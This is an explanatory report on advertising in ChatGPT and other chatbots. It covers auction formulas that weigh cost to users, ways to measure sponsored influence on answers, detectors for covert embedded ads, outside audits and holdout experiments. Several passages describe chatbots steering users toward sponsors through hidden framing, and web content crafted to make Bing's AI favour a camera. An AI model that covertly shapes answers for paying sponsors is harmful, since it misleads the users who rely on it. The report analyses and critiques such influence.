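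## How can ad selection count the cost to the user?

An ad auction can account for users by subtracting an ad's cost to them from what the advertiser would pay, and showing no ad when the cost is higher. OpenAI tells advertisers that its system aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users, but it hasn't published a formula, so outsiders can't tell how much weight users get. Researchers have published their own formulas, and most include the user only indirectly, if at all.

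### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed more about how its ad system works. EconoTimes describes these main stages:

1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for matching ads.
2. A language model with extra training for this job reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks cover each candidate's eligibility, its relevance and how likely users are to engage with it. Other filters apply targeting and policy rules, manage campaign budgets and remove duplicates.
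4. An auction tool picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check can still drop the ad, for example because it is inappropriate.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as an "orchestrator" that interprets several turns of conversation and runs the auctions. Both accounts could be right if the model starts each auction and the tool picks the winner. A fixed auction rule is easier to audit than a model's judgment, but the model still has a lot of influence because it affects which ads become candidates, and only candidates can win.

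Most known user protections, such as the rules on sensitive conversations, are filters that either allow an ad or block it. If a conversation about money worries barely passes the filter, an ad there may compete on the same terms as one beside a recipe. A system that assigned each ad a cost to the user could charge the advertiser more in doubtful cases like this.

OpenAI has described its selection rule differently to users and advertisers. In February, in a passage quoted by Battelle, it told users it would first show the ad most relevant to their chat. Its guide for advertisers describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", in which a high bid can beat a more relevant ad. The February statement may have been accurate at the time, since OpenAI didn't let advertisers bid for clicks until May.

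### A worked auction

Suppose a user asks which mattress suits a hot bedroom, and three advertisers compete for the space below the answer. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what it means by relevance, so this example weights bids by the predicted chance of a click, as search engines commonly do.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Bid × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress maker | $4 | 0.3% | 1.2 cents |
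| Pillow seller | $2 | 0.8% | 1.6 cents |
| Bed shop | $3 | 0.5% | 1.5 cents |

The pillow seller wins despite making the lowest bid, because its ad gets the most clicks. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept it in first place. The pillow seller has to match the bed shop's 1.5 cents per showing, and 0.8% of its own showings lead to a click, so it pays $1.875 per click (1.5 cents divided by 0.8%). OpenAI earns an average of 1.5 cents per showing.

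This rule encourages honest bids. If a click is worth $2 to the pillow seller, bidding $5 wouldn't change the price it pays today, but could make the seller overpay when a rival bids more. Bidding $1.80 would lose the seller a click it could have bought for less than $2.

The argument is simplest when there is only one ad to sell. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports a small test in which several advertisers share one ad unit, also sold by second-price auction. When there are several places to fill, the usual version of the second-price rule no longer guarantees that advertisers do best by bidding honestly.

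So far the user has affected the result only through their chance of clicking. But an ad can also make people use ChatGPT less. Suppose a free user will bring OpenAI another $10 on average, from ads and a possible subscription. If showing the ad makes one user in a thousand leave, each showing costs OpenAI 1 cent in lost future income. The ad earns 1.5 cents, so OpenAI still gains. If one user in five hundred leaves, the cost is 2 cents, and OpenAI does better to show nothing.

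A cost like this works as a minimum price. If it were 1.55 cents per showing, the pillow seller could still win, since its bid is worth 1.6 cents per showing, but it would have to pay about $1.94 per click instead of $1.875. Even a company with no concern for its users has a reason to adopt this rule, because losing them costs it money.

### Relevance and clicks

An ad is relevant to a user if it helps with what they are trying to do, which predicted clicks don't measure. When a user asks about mattresses, the pillow seller's ad might still get the most clicks because its headline is "70% off, ends at midnight".

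Suppose OpenAI also rated how useful each ad was to this user, from 0 to 1, and gave the mattress maker 0.9, the pillow seller 0.3 and the bed shop 0.8. Multiplying the scores in the table by these ratings gives 1.08, 0.48 and 1.2 cents. The bed shop now wins and pays $2.70 per click, or 1.35 cents per showing. Counting usefulness separately would cost OpenAI 0.15 cents per showing, or $1.50 per thousand.

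If OpenAI scored ads by their predicted chance of a click instead of their relevance, advertisers would have a reason to write ads that tempt people more than they inform them. Someone who urgently needs money may also be far more likely than others to click on a loan ad, so the prediction would raise the lender's score just when the ad was most dangerous. OpenAI might then see more clicks and conclude that its ads were becoming more relevant.

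OpenAI checks relevance and engagement separately, so it may well avoid this mistake, but it hasn't said which it uses to weight bids. It also lets advertisers optimise for purchases, which are an imperfect sign of usefulness but usually a better one than clicks.

Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, propose a way to predict clicks on embedded ads, for which no public click records exist. Their method has four steps:

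1. A language model scores each ad from 1 to 5 for relevance, quality of writing, novelty, credibility, urgency and warmth.
2. A formula estimates how likely each of 30 simulated people, with different personalities, would be to click.
3. The researchers average these estimates and train a small model to predict the average.
4. The prediction goes into an auction, with a payment rule that makes honest bidding the best strategy.

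The formula in the second step is:

click score = writing quality × (relevance / 5) × (1 + 0.5m)

Here m runs from −1 to 1, depending on how well the ad's other features suit the person's personality. For example, a novel product scores higher for someone open to new experiences. An ad with a relevance of 5 and a writing quality of 2.5 starts with a score of 2.5, while one with a relevance of 3 and a writing quality of 5 starts with 3. The less relevant ad therefore wins if the bids are equal, and a good personality match could raise its score by up to half.

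The trained model responded correctly to changes in relevance in 79% of tests, compared with 60% to 67% for three larger models asked to judge directly. It also agreed with five human annotators in 86% of choices between pairs of ads. But it learned about clicking from simulated people, so these results don't show that it can predict real clicks.

Turner-Smith and colleagues want to evaluate ads for both usefulness and commercial value, and their model scores relevance and coherence separately. But their pricing rule uses only the click score, so the user's benefit counts only when it leads to clicks. They also suggest using the score to train models that write ads. El and Zou's sales experiment suggests caution here, because training on what simulated customers preferred made pitches slightly more misleading.

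### Adding ads to a finished answer

Most academic auctions sell space inside the answer, which ChatGPT doesn't do. One approach is to write the answer first and then insert ready-made ads. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, do this as follows:

1. Advertisers bid in advance on broad categories, such as hotels or airlines, without seeing any user's chat.
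2. The chatbot writes a complete answer with no ads.
3. For each gap between passages, the system estimates the probability that the reader has each category in mind at that point.
4. It multiplies an advertiser's bids by these probabilities and adds them up to estimate what the gap is worth to that advertiser.
5. It chooses the set of ads and gaps with the highest total value.
6. Each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the other advertisers' total value.

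In one of the paper's examples, an electronics shop bids 20 for space in a travel answer, but electronics fit the text so badly that the best gap is worth only 5 to the shop. A travel company whose bids on hotels and airlines total 6 would win the gap because both categories fit there perfectly. It would pay 5, the value the shop loses by not getting the gap.

In this design, the chatbot never rewrites the ads, so the company can label each one and check it before anyone sees it. The auction is also fast, taking about 1.25 seconds on a laptop with 100,000 simulated advertisers and 100 gaps.

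The auction maximises the combined welfare of the advertisers and the company. Payments between them cancel out, leaving only what the ads are worth to the advertisers. The formula omits the user's welfare, although users may benefit indirectly from ads that fit the text. Xu and colleagues surveyed 48 people, of whom 65% considered ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% acceptable. An auction that counted this dislike might often show no ads, but theirs has to insert a fixed number in every answer. Someone who asked for help with a eulogy would get as many ads as someone who asked about hotels. A simple fix would be to make that number a maximum and subtract a penalty for each ad from the total that the auction maximises.

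How well an ad fits an answer is also a poor measure of whether it serves the user. Xu and colleagues asked 36 people to rate how well ten categories of ad suited 31 places in chatbot answers. GPT-5's ratings matched the group's average about as closely as the averaged ratings of two randomly chosen people did. This is encouraging for a company that wants its ads to read smoothly, but an ad for a payday loan could fit a paragraph about overdue rent perfectly and still be against the user's interest.

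### Blending ads into the answer

Mordo, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2024), in *Sponsored Question Answering*, put the user's benefit directly into the auction. The platform first writes an answer without ads and blends it with each advertiser's ad to make several sponsored answers. Each advertiser bids on its own version. The platform then shows the version with the highest total of two numbers:

platform value = benefit to the user + advertiser's bid

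Suppose advertiser A bids 10 cents for an answer worth 2 cents to the user, and advertiser B bids 7 cents for one worth 6 cents. B wins by 13 to 12. It pays the lowest bid that would still have matched A:

payment = A's bid + user's benefit from A − user's benefit from B = 10 + 2 − 6 = 6 cents

An advertiser whose ad does more for the user can therefore win with a lower bid and pay less. Mordo and colleagues prove that advertisers do best by bidding what the answer is worth to them. When they do, the auction maximises the sum of the user's benefit and the winning advertiser's value.

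That makes it the clearest example of an auction that accounts for the user's benefit, but it doesn't solve the hardest part, which is measuring the benefit of an answer in cents. A company that overestimated how much users liked sponsored answers could use the formula and still serve them badly. The platform also has to pick one of the sponsored answers, even when showing no ad would be better. If it could enter the original answer in the auction with a bid of zero, and that answer was worth 14 cents to the user, the original answer would beat both A and B.

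### Auctions over words and whole replies

Other designs let advertisers influence the answer as the chatbot writes it. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2024), Dütting and colleagues give each advertiser its own language model. Before each word, every model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the auction combines them. Under one of their rules, an advertiser's influence is proportional to its bid. If an airline bids $3 and its model gives "beach" a 60% chance, while a resort bids $1 and its model gives it 20%, the combined chance is 50%.

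The bids reflect what the advertisers want in the text. The rule doesn't account for the reader's interests unless the company enters its own model to bid on the reader's behalf. Mordo and colleagues point out that Dütting and colleagues, unlike them, don't define a measure of social welfare.

*AdSteer* (2026) uses the chatbot's probabilities to limit what advertisers can buy. When several ads compete for the same place in the text, the auction multiplies each bid by a keyword weight and by the probability that the model would have chosen that word without advertising. With equal weights, a brand that bids $1 and has a 10% chance of appearing without advertising beats a brand that bids $4 and has a 2% chance. An advertiser pays only if its whole keyword appears in the answer.

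The probability keeps out brands that make no sense in the sentence, but it doesn't show whether a product is good for the user. It also favours brands the model already tends to mention, which are often the best known.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken's *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) holds the auction over whole replies. The system generates several candidate replies, and advertisers report how much each is worth to them. It then picks one at random, with odds that depend on the advertisers' total value and on how likely an unsponsored model would be to write that reply:

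weight of a reply = unsponsored probability × exp(total advertiser value / τ)

The parameter τ (tau) limits how much advertisers can influence the reply, and a higher τ gives them less influence. Suppose the unsponsored model is twice as likely to write reply A as reply B, and that B is worth a total of 1 to advertisers while A is worth nothing to them. If τ is 1, the system chooses B 58% of the time. If τ is 5, it chooses B only 38% of the time, not much more than the 33% it would without advertising.

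This auction maximises the advertisers' value minus a penalty for departing from the unsponsored model. The formula accounts for the user's interest only if the unsponsored model is a good guide to it. The penalty measures how unusual a reply is, but a small change can still do a lot of harm. Replacing one loan company's name with another barely changes the text, yet it could cost the borrower hundreds of dollars.

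Xu and colleagues also object that auctions over words slow down the answer, and that readers may have trouble recognising ads blended into it. Such auctions therefore need stronger user protection than auctions for an ad box below the answer, but so far they offer little.

### Deciding question by question

All of these auctions choose among ads. A company can also decide, each time a user asks something, whether to show an ad at all. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models this decision for a company that also sells an ad-free subscription.

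In their model, a free user either reads the answer or goes elsewhere. Ad-free answers build up good experience, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Answers with ads build up ad exposure, which makes the user more likely to leave for good. The company compares the money it can make now with the effect on its future income:

gain from showing an ad = R × p + β × (W_ad − W_free)

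R is the ad income if the user reads the answer, and p is the chance that they do. W_ad is the future income the company can expect from this user after an answer with an ad, and W_free is the future income it can expect after an answer without one. The discount factor β, which is below 1, makes future income count for less than income today.

Suppose R is 1.5 cents, p is 90% and β is 0.95. If the ad reduces expected future income by 1 cent, the company gains 0.4 cents by showing it. If the reduction is 2 cents, the company loses 0.55 cents and should leave the ad out.

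The best policy uses a cutoff to decide when to show ads. The company shows them when they pay well and leaves them out when the user is sensitive to ads or would be most impressed by an ad-free answer. It shows fewer ads when competitors are stronger, because annoyed users have better alternatives. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of 500 users over 20 periods, always showing ads brought in more money early on but left the company with fewer users and subscribers.

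The simulation illustrates the theory but can't confirm it, because the researchers built in the assumption that ads drive people away. The theory is also inconsistent about how ads affect subscriptions. In the main text, seeing more ads makes users quicker to subscribe, presumably to escape them, while an appendix assumes that it makes them slower. If the main text is right, a company has some reason to make its free plan annoying.

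Field evidence from a search service, though not from a chatbot, supports setting the number of ads separately for each query. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports a 66-day randomised experiment in which showing more ads greatly increased ad revenue but reduced purchases and other engagement. The extra ads earned a lot on searches where advertisers made many sales, and little or nothing where they made few. The researchers then deployed a system that set the number of ads for each query, covering 77 million searches in 22 days. It earned about as much as showing many ads every time, and kept purchases closer to the level seen with few ads.

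In that case, leaving out ads that people didn't buy from cost the company little. Doing so spares users useless ads, but it doesn't protect them from ads that succeed in selling them things they shouldn't buy.

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues add the user's benefit to the company's income and ask when the two goals lead to the same decision. They prove that the decisions must agree when the company's gain or loss from showing an ad is large enough, so they conclude that the goals can conflict only when the company is nearly indifferent. But "nearly indifferent" covers a wide range. With the simulation's β of 0.95 and user benefits of at most 1 cent per question, the proof guarantees agreement only when the company has more than 40 cents at stake. An ad that earns 1.5 cents will rarely put close to that much at stake. The goals may still agree below 40 cents, but the proof doesn't guarantee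 it.

### Harm that doesn't make people leave

An ad system that accounts for lost future use protects people only if bad ads make them use the chatbot less or decide not to subscribe. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a user who will never subscribe, and whose chance of leaving doesn't depend on ads, gets an ad with every answer. Someone who relies on ChatGPT for companionship or can't afford an alternative could be close to that position.

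Suppose a lender's ad appears below a general question about household bills. One viewer in 200 clicks, and one in ten of those takes out a loan that leaves them $200 worse off. The average harm is 10 cents per showing, more than six times what the ad in the worked auction earned. Yet the borrowers may blame the lender, or never learn that a cheaper loan was available. They might use ChatGPT more, to ask for help with the debt, and the company's estimate of lost use would then make the ad look good for business.

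Zac and Gal's shoppers spent more on clothes without noticing that a chatbot had steered them, so they would have had no reason to leave either. The estimate also leaves out people who don't use the chatbot, such as the dinner guest with a nut allergy.

An operator could subtract expected harm to the user from an ad's score, as well as lost use. To estimate that harm, it would need to know what happened after the sale, including refunds, complaints and missed repayments. Advertisers can already report purchases to OpenAI, but they have little reason to report that customers regretted them.

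Even with a perfect estimate, charging for harm would let an advertiser pay to cause it. If the operator charged the lender for the full 10 cents of harm per showing, a bid of $3 per click would fail because it is worth only 1.5 cents per showing. A bid of $30 would be worth 15 cents and could win. The lender would pay at least $20 per click, and the operator would keep the money while borrowers bore the loss. Non-maleficence therefore supports some limits that no bid can override, such as keeping all loan ads away from questions about paying bills.

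## How can the effects of ads be measured and checked?

To measure an ad's influence on a chatbot, you compare what users get with the ad and what they would have got without it. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the change in the chance that a product is recommended or chosen when someone intervenes for commercial reasons:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The intervention, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor, is π, and ∅ means no intervention.

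Suppose a chatbot with no sponsor answers the same question about mattresses for a hot bedroom 1,000 times and recommends one maker's mattress in 120 answers. When instructed to favour that maker, it recommends the mattress in 180 of 1,000 answers. The instruction's influence is 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. With only 100 answers of each kind, the same gap could easily be chance.

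The "do" in the formula means the tester switches the sponsorship on or off. Comparing advertisers with other companies would be misleading, because big brands advertise more and also appear more often in the text used to train models. A chatbot might recommend their mattresses more often even if it had no information about the ads.

Influence isn't always harmful. If the sponsor's mattress is cooler and cheaper than the one the chatbot would otherwise have recommended, the extra 6 points are good for users. Qiu and Mei accept that people with little time can benefit when a system shows them a relevant product, so a tester also has to check whether users ended up with a better or worse product.

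### Four levels of influence

Qiu and Mei describe four levels at which a company could pay for influence.

| Level | Example | What a tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Product mention | A recipe names one brand of hot sauce | How often the brand would appear without payment |
| Framing | Advice on getting fit dwells on treadmills because a treadmill maker paid | What a neutral answer would have included |
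| Redirection of action | An AI agent searches Expedia and not Booking.com | What the user would otherwise have done |
| Long-term preference | Months of answers treat one brand as the standard | How the user's tastes would otherwise have developed |

Product mentions are the easiest effect of advertising to find, because the brand's name is in the text. But a user who sees the name can't tell which product the chatbot would have mentioned without advertising.

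Framing can promote a product without naming it. Suppose a chatbot recommends a treadmill to 20% of people who ask how to get fit, and half of those people end up with the leading brand, which gives the brand 10% of everyone who asks. If the maker pays for answers that favour treadmills and the chatbot now recommends one to 40% of people, the brand's share rises to 20%, even though the chatbot never mentions it. The answer contains no sentence to label as sponsored, and every statement about treadmills may be true. A tester has to notice that the answer says less about running shoes than it would have without the payment, and most quality measures detect false statements but not omissions.

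Redirection is harder to detect because the effect comes after the answer. A chatbot might suggest a follow-up question or a link that leads to a sponsor. Perplexity did this with sponsored follow-up questions, which it has reportedly phased out. The suggestion may also be useful, and the user might have visited the sponsor anyway. An agent that books travel can redirect users through its choice of website, since if it searches only Expedia, it won't find hotels that aren't listed there.

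A change in long-term preferences may not be visible in any single conversation. After a year of answers that treat one brand as the obvious choice, a user may ask for it by name, and the request will look like their own idea. To detect this, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't receive such answers over several months. Friends, shops and other ads would also shape their tastes during that time. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of chatbots changing long-term preferences for commercial purposes, though experiments on politics and conspiracy theories show that conversations with a model can change beliefs.

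Under one proposal, commercial influence must meet three practical requirements for people to trust it. Identification means someone can tell that an intervention happened and which part of the process it affected. Estimation means someone can work out how the outcome would have differed without the intervention. Contestability means the user can discount, refuse or reverse it.

The labelled box below ChatGPT's recipes does fairly well on identification and contestability, since users can see the ad and hide it. Users can't estimate its effect on what people buy, but OpenAI could. Paid framing in an answer about treadmills would fail on identification, estimation and contestability for an ordinary user, who wouldn't know there was anything to refuse.

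### Comparing answers with and without a sponsor

The most direct test is to run the same conversation many times with and without the sponsorship, keeping the model, the user's history and everything else constant. The tester then compares which products the chatbot mentions, what it says about them and what it leaves out.

The headphone test included an unsponsored version for comparison, and the estimated influence of one-sided questions was 30 percentage points. The flight test had no unsponsored version.

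Small effects take many answers to detect. Detecting a rise from 12% to 13% in how often a chatbot recommends a mattress, for example, would take about 17,000 answers with the sponsor and 17,000 without. An operator could generate these overnight without involving any users. Scoring them is harder, because an LLM judge's verdict often changes when two answers are shown in the opposite order. Counting brand names is more reliable but would miss differences in how the answers describe the brand.

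The unsponsored answer may not be neutral either. Sellers can write web pages that change what a chatbot says without paying its operator. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which manipulated web content made Bing's AI 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. If the same content shapes both the sponsored and unsponsored answers, comparing them will not reveal its effect. An assistant with no ads could therefore show no influence from its operator and still steer people towards the sellers who were best at manipulating it.

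Researchers can also use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions and scores for comparing systems. *GEM-Bench* has three datasets covering chatbots and search, and scores answers with ads for user satisfaction and engagement. It compares models that write the ad into the answer from the start with systems that write an ad-free answer first and then add the ad. The second method takes more processing, but testers can use the ad-free draft as a baseline.

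High scores for satisfaction and engagement don't show that an ad had little influence. In the e-book experiment, people enjoyed the persuasive chatbot as much as the neutral one, so a system could score well on these measures while steering most of its users.

### Detecting embedded ads

Outsiders usually can't switch sponsorship off, so they may have to look for ads in the chatbot's answers. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can find such ads when advertisers change their style. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot looks up documents and writes its answer from them.

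The researchers trained detectors on 44,727 answers based on the output of Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and two other AI search services. Language models had inserted ads into 13,996 of them. To test the detectors, the researchers had newer models rewrite the ads in 1,904 answers, making each ad either overt or covert and either emotional or rational. A covert, rational ad mentions the product's name unobtrusively and gives a sensible reason to choose it, such as a lower price.

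That was the hardest style for nearly every detector. The table shows the share of ads that three of the seven detectors found.

| Detector | How it works | Ads in the familiar style | Covert, rational ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Labels each word or part of a word as ad or not | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM | Checks whether two neighbouring sentences belong together | 93.8% | 62.7% |
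| Random forest | Looks only at which words each sentence contains | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector barely got worse, which helps auditors who have powerful computers to run it. But an ad blocker would ideally run on the user's own phone or laptop, and the random forest, one of the detectors that need the least computing power, missed more than half of these ads.

False alarms matter more when ads are rare. In the test data, ModernBERT wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the answers without ads, and the random forest flagged about 5%. Suppose 300 of 10,000 answers contain a covert ad. ModernBERT would find 297 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so 93% of its warnings would be correct. The random forest would find 129 and raise about 520 false alarms, so only one warning in five would be correct.

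A detector may do worse on a real chatbot than in these tests. Heineking and colleagues knew of no public collection of real ads written by language models, so they made their own. They also chose the new styles in advance, whereas an advertiser could keep rewriting an ad until a detector missed it.

A detector also can't determine whether anyone paid for a recommendation. A chatbot may praise a calorie-counting app because the app is popular or because someone paid, and the wording could be the same in both cases. To prove payment, an investigator would need a contract, the operator's instructions or a comparison with unsponsored answers. Paid framing that names no product would be even harder for this kind of detector to find.

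### Audits from outside

Researchers can study ChatGPT's real ads by creating accounts and recording what appears. The study that Friedler and colleagues discussed for Brookings used 91 fake accounts and found that accounts from poorer neighbourhoods received more ads. This method works well for checking labels, counting ads and finding ads in conversations that should have none. Other researchers can repeat it without OpenAI's help.

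Fake accounts can't show how an ad affects a person, because no real person is trusting the answer or buying the product. They may also get more or fewer ads than a real person would, because ChatGPT predicts users' ages partly from how they use it, and a program might ask hundreds of questions on a schedule. The results can also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ad rules changed four times between March and mid-August. The total had reached seven by 20 November.

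A paid account is a flawed baseline for measuring the effects of ads, even though OpenAI shows no ads on the Plus and Pro plans. If a Plus account recommended different mattresses from a Free one, the cause could be a better model or a longer memory rather than the absence of ads.

Users could instead donate their chats, along with the ads they saw. This would show how ads follow real conversations about debt, illness or divorce, which researchers can otherwise only imitate. But the people with the most sensitive chats are probably the least willing to donate them. Chats can also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

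An outsider could come closer to a true experiment by buying ads. A researcher might advertise a small mattress brand in randomly chosen weeks and ask ChatGPT for mattress recommendations every day. If ads don't influence answers, the brand should appear equally often in weeks with and without ads. OpenAI might object, because its *Advertising Terms* forbid advertisers from reverse engineering any part of the ad service or the systems behind it. The test would also miss slower effects. If OpenAI trained a later model on data from the ads, the brand could appear more often in every week, including those without ads.

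### Holding ads back from some users

An operator can measure the effects of ads by randomly choosing some users to see none, called a holdout group, and comparing them with everyone else. Because the selection is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, including in age and income, so a lasting difference between them probably comes from the ads.

The test has to be large. Suppose 60% of users without ads come back the next week, and the operator wants to know whether ads lower this to 59.5%. A common rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

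n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d² = 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.005² = 153,600

p is the usual return rate, and d is the smallest change worth detecting. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if ads have no effect (5% significance). A more exact formula gives about 151,000.

A drop of half a percentage point across the 1.1 billion people who don't pay for ChatGPT would mean 5.5 million fewer returning. Only OpenAI can run this test, because outsiders can't assign ads to hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users. At the rate of $3 billion a year that OpenAI's chief financial officer gave after Cyber Monday, ads earn less than $3 a year per non-paying user, so keeping 154,000 people free of ads for a year would cost only about $420,000 in lost ad income.

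Detecting rare harms takes larger groups. Suppose ads raise the share of users who take out a ruinous loan from 10 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. Detecting that increase would take about 785,000 users in each group, and the operator would also need a way to learn about the loans. If only 2% of users are vulnerable, detecting a fall of half a percentage point in their return rate would take about 7.7 million users in each group, unless the operator could identify the vulnerable users in advance. ChatGPT has enough users for both tests.

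The operator also has to keep counting people who leave, because those who remain may be just as satisfied as the holdout group.

Comparing users with a holdout group that sees no ads can underestimate the harm in two ways, and a larger sample wouldn't fix either. People in the holdout group still read the news and talk to friends, so if the existence of ads makes them doubt ChatGPT, trust falls in both groups. They also use the same model as everyone else. If the company trained that model to encourage purchases, both groups would get worse answers, and the comparison wouldn't show the harm. An operator would have to compare models trained with and without the commercial data to detect that harm.

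### Why a short test can miss a slow loss of trust

Chatbot companies often test changes for about a week. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for an assistant at Meta. Randomised experiments are the standard way to decide whether a change improves engagement, and each takes seven days to produce a result. To decide which changes to test first, the researchers trained a model to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours.

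The predictions were useful. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the full system never predicted that engagement would rise when it fell significantly, or the reverse. But those experiments tested new models and instructions, not ads. Users may also return within six hours because the last answer was wrong or because they are lonely, so returning doesn't necessarily mean they were well served.

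Suppose ads lower the weekly return rate by a tenth of a percentage point in the first week, two-tenths in the second and so on. A one-week test with 154,000 users in each group would have less than a one in ten chance of detecting the drop. After five weeks the drop would reach half a point, which a test with groups of that size could probably detect, and after a year it would be about five points.

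Trust could plausibly fall this slowly. A person may need weeks to discover that a recommended mattress is too hot, and several bad purchases before blaming the chatbot. A short test can also make ads look worse than they are if people later get used to them. In either case, the operator has to keep the same people in the holdout group for months and track how the gap changes.

*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of OpenAI's October announcement, reports that OpenAI is exploring a similar method for advertisers. It is working with three measurement companies on experiments that compare geographic areas to learn how many sales the ads cause. One of the companies, WorkMagic, found a statistically significant increase in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with 67% of the extra purchases coming from new customers. OpenAI could compare the same areas to learn whether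 ads change how much people trust or use ChatGPT.

### Who can verify answer independence?

OpenAI's main evidence that ads don't influence answers is its own statement, reported by EconoTimes, that it keeps the ad and answer systems separate. An engineer with access to the code could check this, but users and advertisers can't. Even if the code is separate, ads could still influence answers through training, so an auditor would also need to see OpenAI's training data.

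OpenAI said in March that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics." Even full figures wouldn't show whether ads affect the chatbot's answers, because people can trust an answer that a sponsor has influenced.

In a 5 October post, OpenAI discussed building confidence that its ads follow its principles. The new outside checks it described there are pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS), two companies that tell advertisers whether their ads appear beside suitable content. The chief executive of IAS said the company would independently assess OpenAI's safeguards across a broad range of scenarios while protecting the privacy of real conversations.

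Brand suitability checks could help users as well as advertisers. A mattress company and a grieving widower, for example, both have reason to keep the company's ads out of his conversation. But the checks cover only where an ad appears, so a chatbot could pass them by showing the ad in a suitable conversation, even if its answer also praised the sponsor's mattress.

The pilots are also hard to evaluate. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* that IAS is reporting only to a select group of advertisers. IAS hasn't said how many advertisers are included, or whether it gets its data from OpenAI, runs its own code or tests sample conversations. If OpenAI chooses the data, that choice limits how independent IAS's measurements can be.

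Claire Holubowskyj of the research firm Enders Analysis told Digiday that OpenAI needs external verification to prove its ads work because it won't share chats with advertisers. Digiday adds that nobody has settled how to measure influence inside a conversation. Advertisers are paying for work on measurement because they want to know what they get for their money. They have less reason to pay for proof that ads don't affect the chatbot's answers.

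In a convincing test of whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers, an outside auditor would choose the questions without telling OpenAI in advance, have the live system answer them with ads on and off, and publish the results. If ChatGPT recommended a given mattress equally often in 17,000 answers with ads and 17,000 without, the auditor could rule out a change of more than about 0.7 percentage points in that rate. This would be much stronger evidence than a company's description of its own code, though it wouldn't prove that ads had no influence. The auditor would also have to repeat the test after major updates.

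### What to measure

OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, said the company wants its ad business judged by whether ads help people get things done, according to AdExchanger's *We are clearly in the advertising business now*. That is a better goal than clicks or time spent, but measuring it requires evidence from after the purchase. An operator could compare users who see ads with users who don't on five outcomes.

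| Outcome | What to measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Total income per user over a year, including subscriptions, minus computing costs | Ad income alone, which leaves out users who stopped using the chatbot |
| Answer quality | Accuracy, omissions and changes in recommendations, with and without sponsorship | An average over all topics, if ads affect only shopping questions |
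| Trust | Whether people rely on good answers and question bad ones, and whether they still share needed details | A trust rating from people who didn't notice the ads |
| Wellbeing | Surveys months later about money, health, relationships and loneliness | Satisfaction at the end of a chat |
| Harm | Refunds, complaints, unaffordable loans and ads in sensitive conversations, with separate figures for vulnerable groups | A low average rate |

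Wellbeing surveys are feasible at this scale. If people rate their lives from 0 to 10 and their answers typically vary by about 2 points, detecting an average fall of 0.05 points takes around 25,000 replies from each group. If one person in ten replies, the operator has to invite 250,000 people per group. The operator should also check that the two groups reply at similar rates, because people who are struggling may be less likely to answer.

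Harm in sensitive conversations is harder to count because an operator can't use its filter to find the cases the filter missed. Someone has to read conversations the filter treated as ordinary, with the users' permission. If 2% of conversations are sensitive and the filter misses 1% of those, reviewers would have to read about 500,000 random conversations to find 100 misses. They could find them faster by reading more of the conversations the filter almost blocked, but they would still need some random ones to find users like the widower who asks only for easy dinners for one.

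## Is carrying ads compatible with loyalty to the user?

Whether a company can sell ads and stay loyal to its users depends on what loyalty requires. OpenAI says it is enough to keep ads from affecting the assistant's answers. Anthropic argues that even ads outside the answers give a company the wrong incentives. Some academics would hold chatbot companies to the same duty of loyalty that requires lawyers and trustees to put the interests of the people they serve before their own.

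### OpenAI's case for separated ads

OpenAI defends ads partly as a way to serve people who can't pay. In February 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials in a post quoted in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026). "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," he wrote, whereas OpenAI also needed to reach billions of people who can't afford subscriptions. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* quotes more of the post, in which Altman argues that "access creates agency" and that ChatGPT has more free users in Texas than Claude has total users in the United States.

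On this view, a company can also let users down by giving them too little access. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), Asad Awan, an OpenAI executive who works on ads, says free users are frustrated when the assistant stops after five questions. He wants ads to pay for higher limits.

OpenAI also argues that ads needn't make the help less honest, because the model has no information about whether an ad is on the screen. Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, went further in an interview, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red* (Heath, 2026). She said that if a user asks about two advertisers, ChatGPT might reply that one is good and the other isn't, and she accepted that some brands would hate this. Criticising a paying advertiser when asked would be better evidence of loyalty than merely ignoring the ad.

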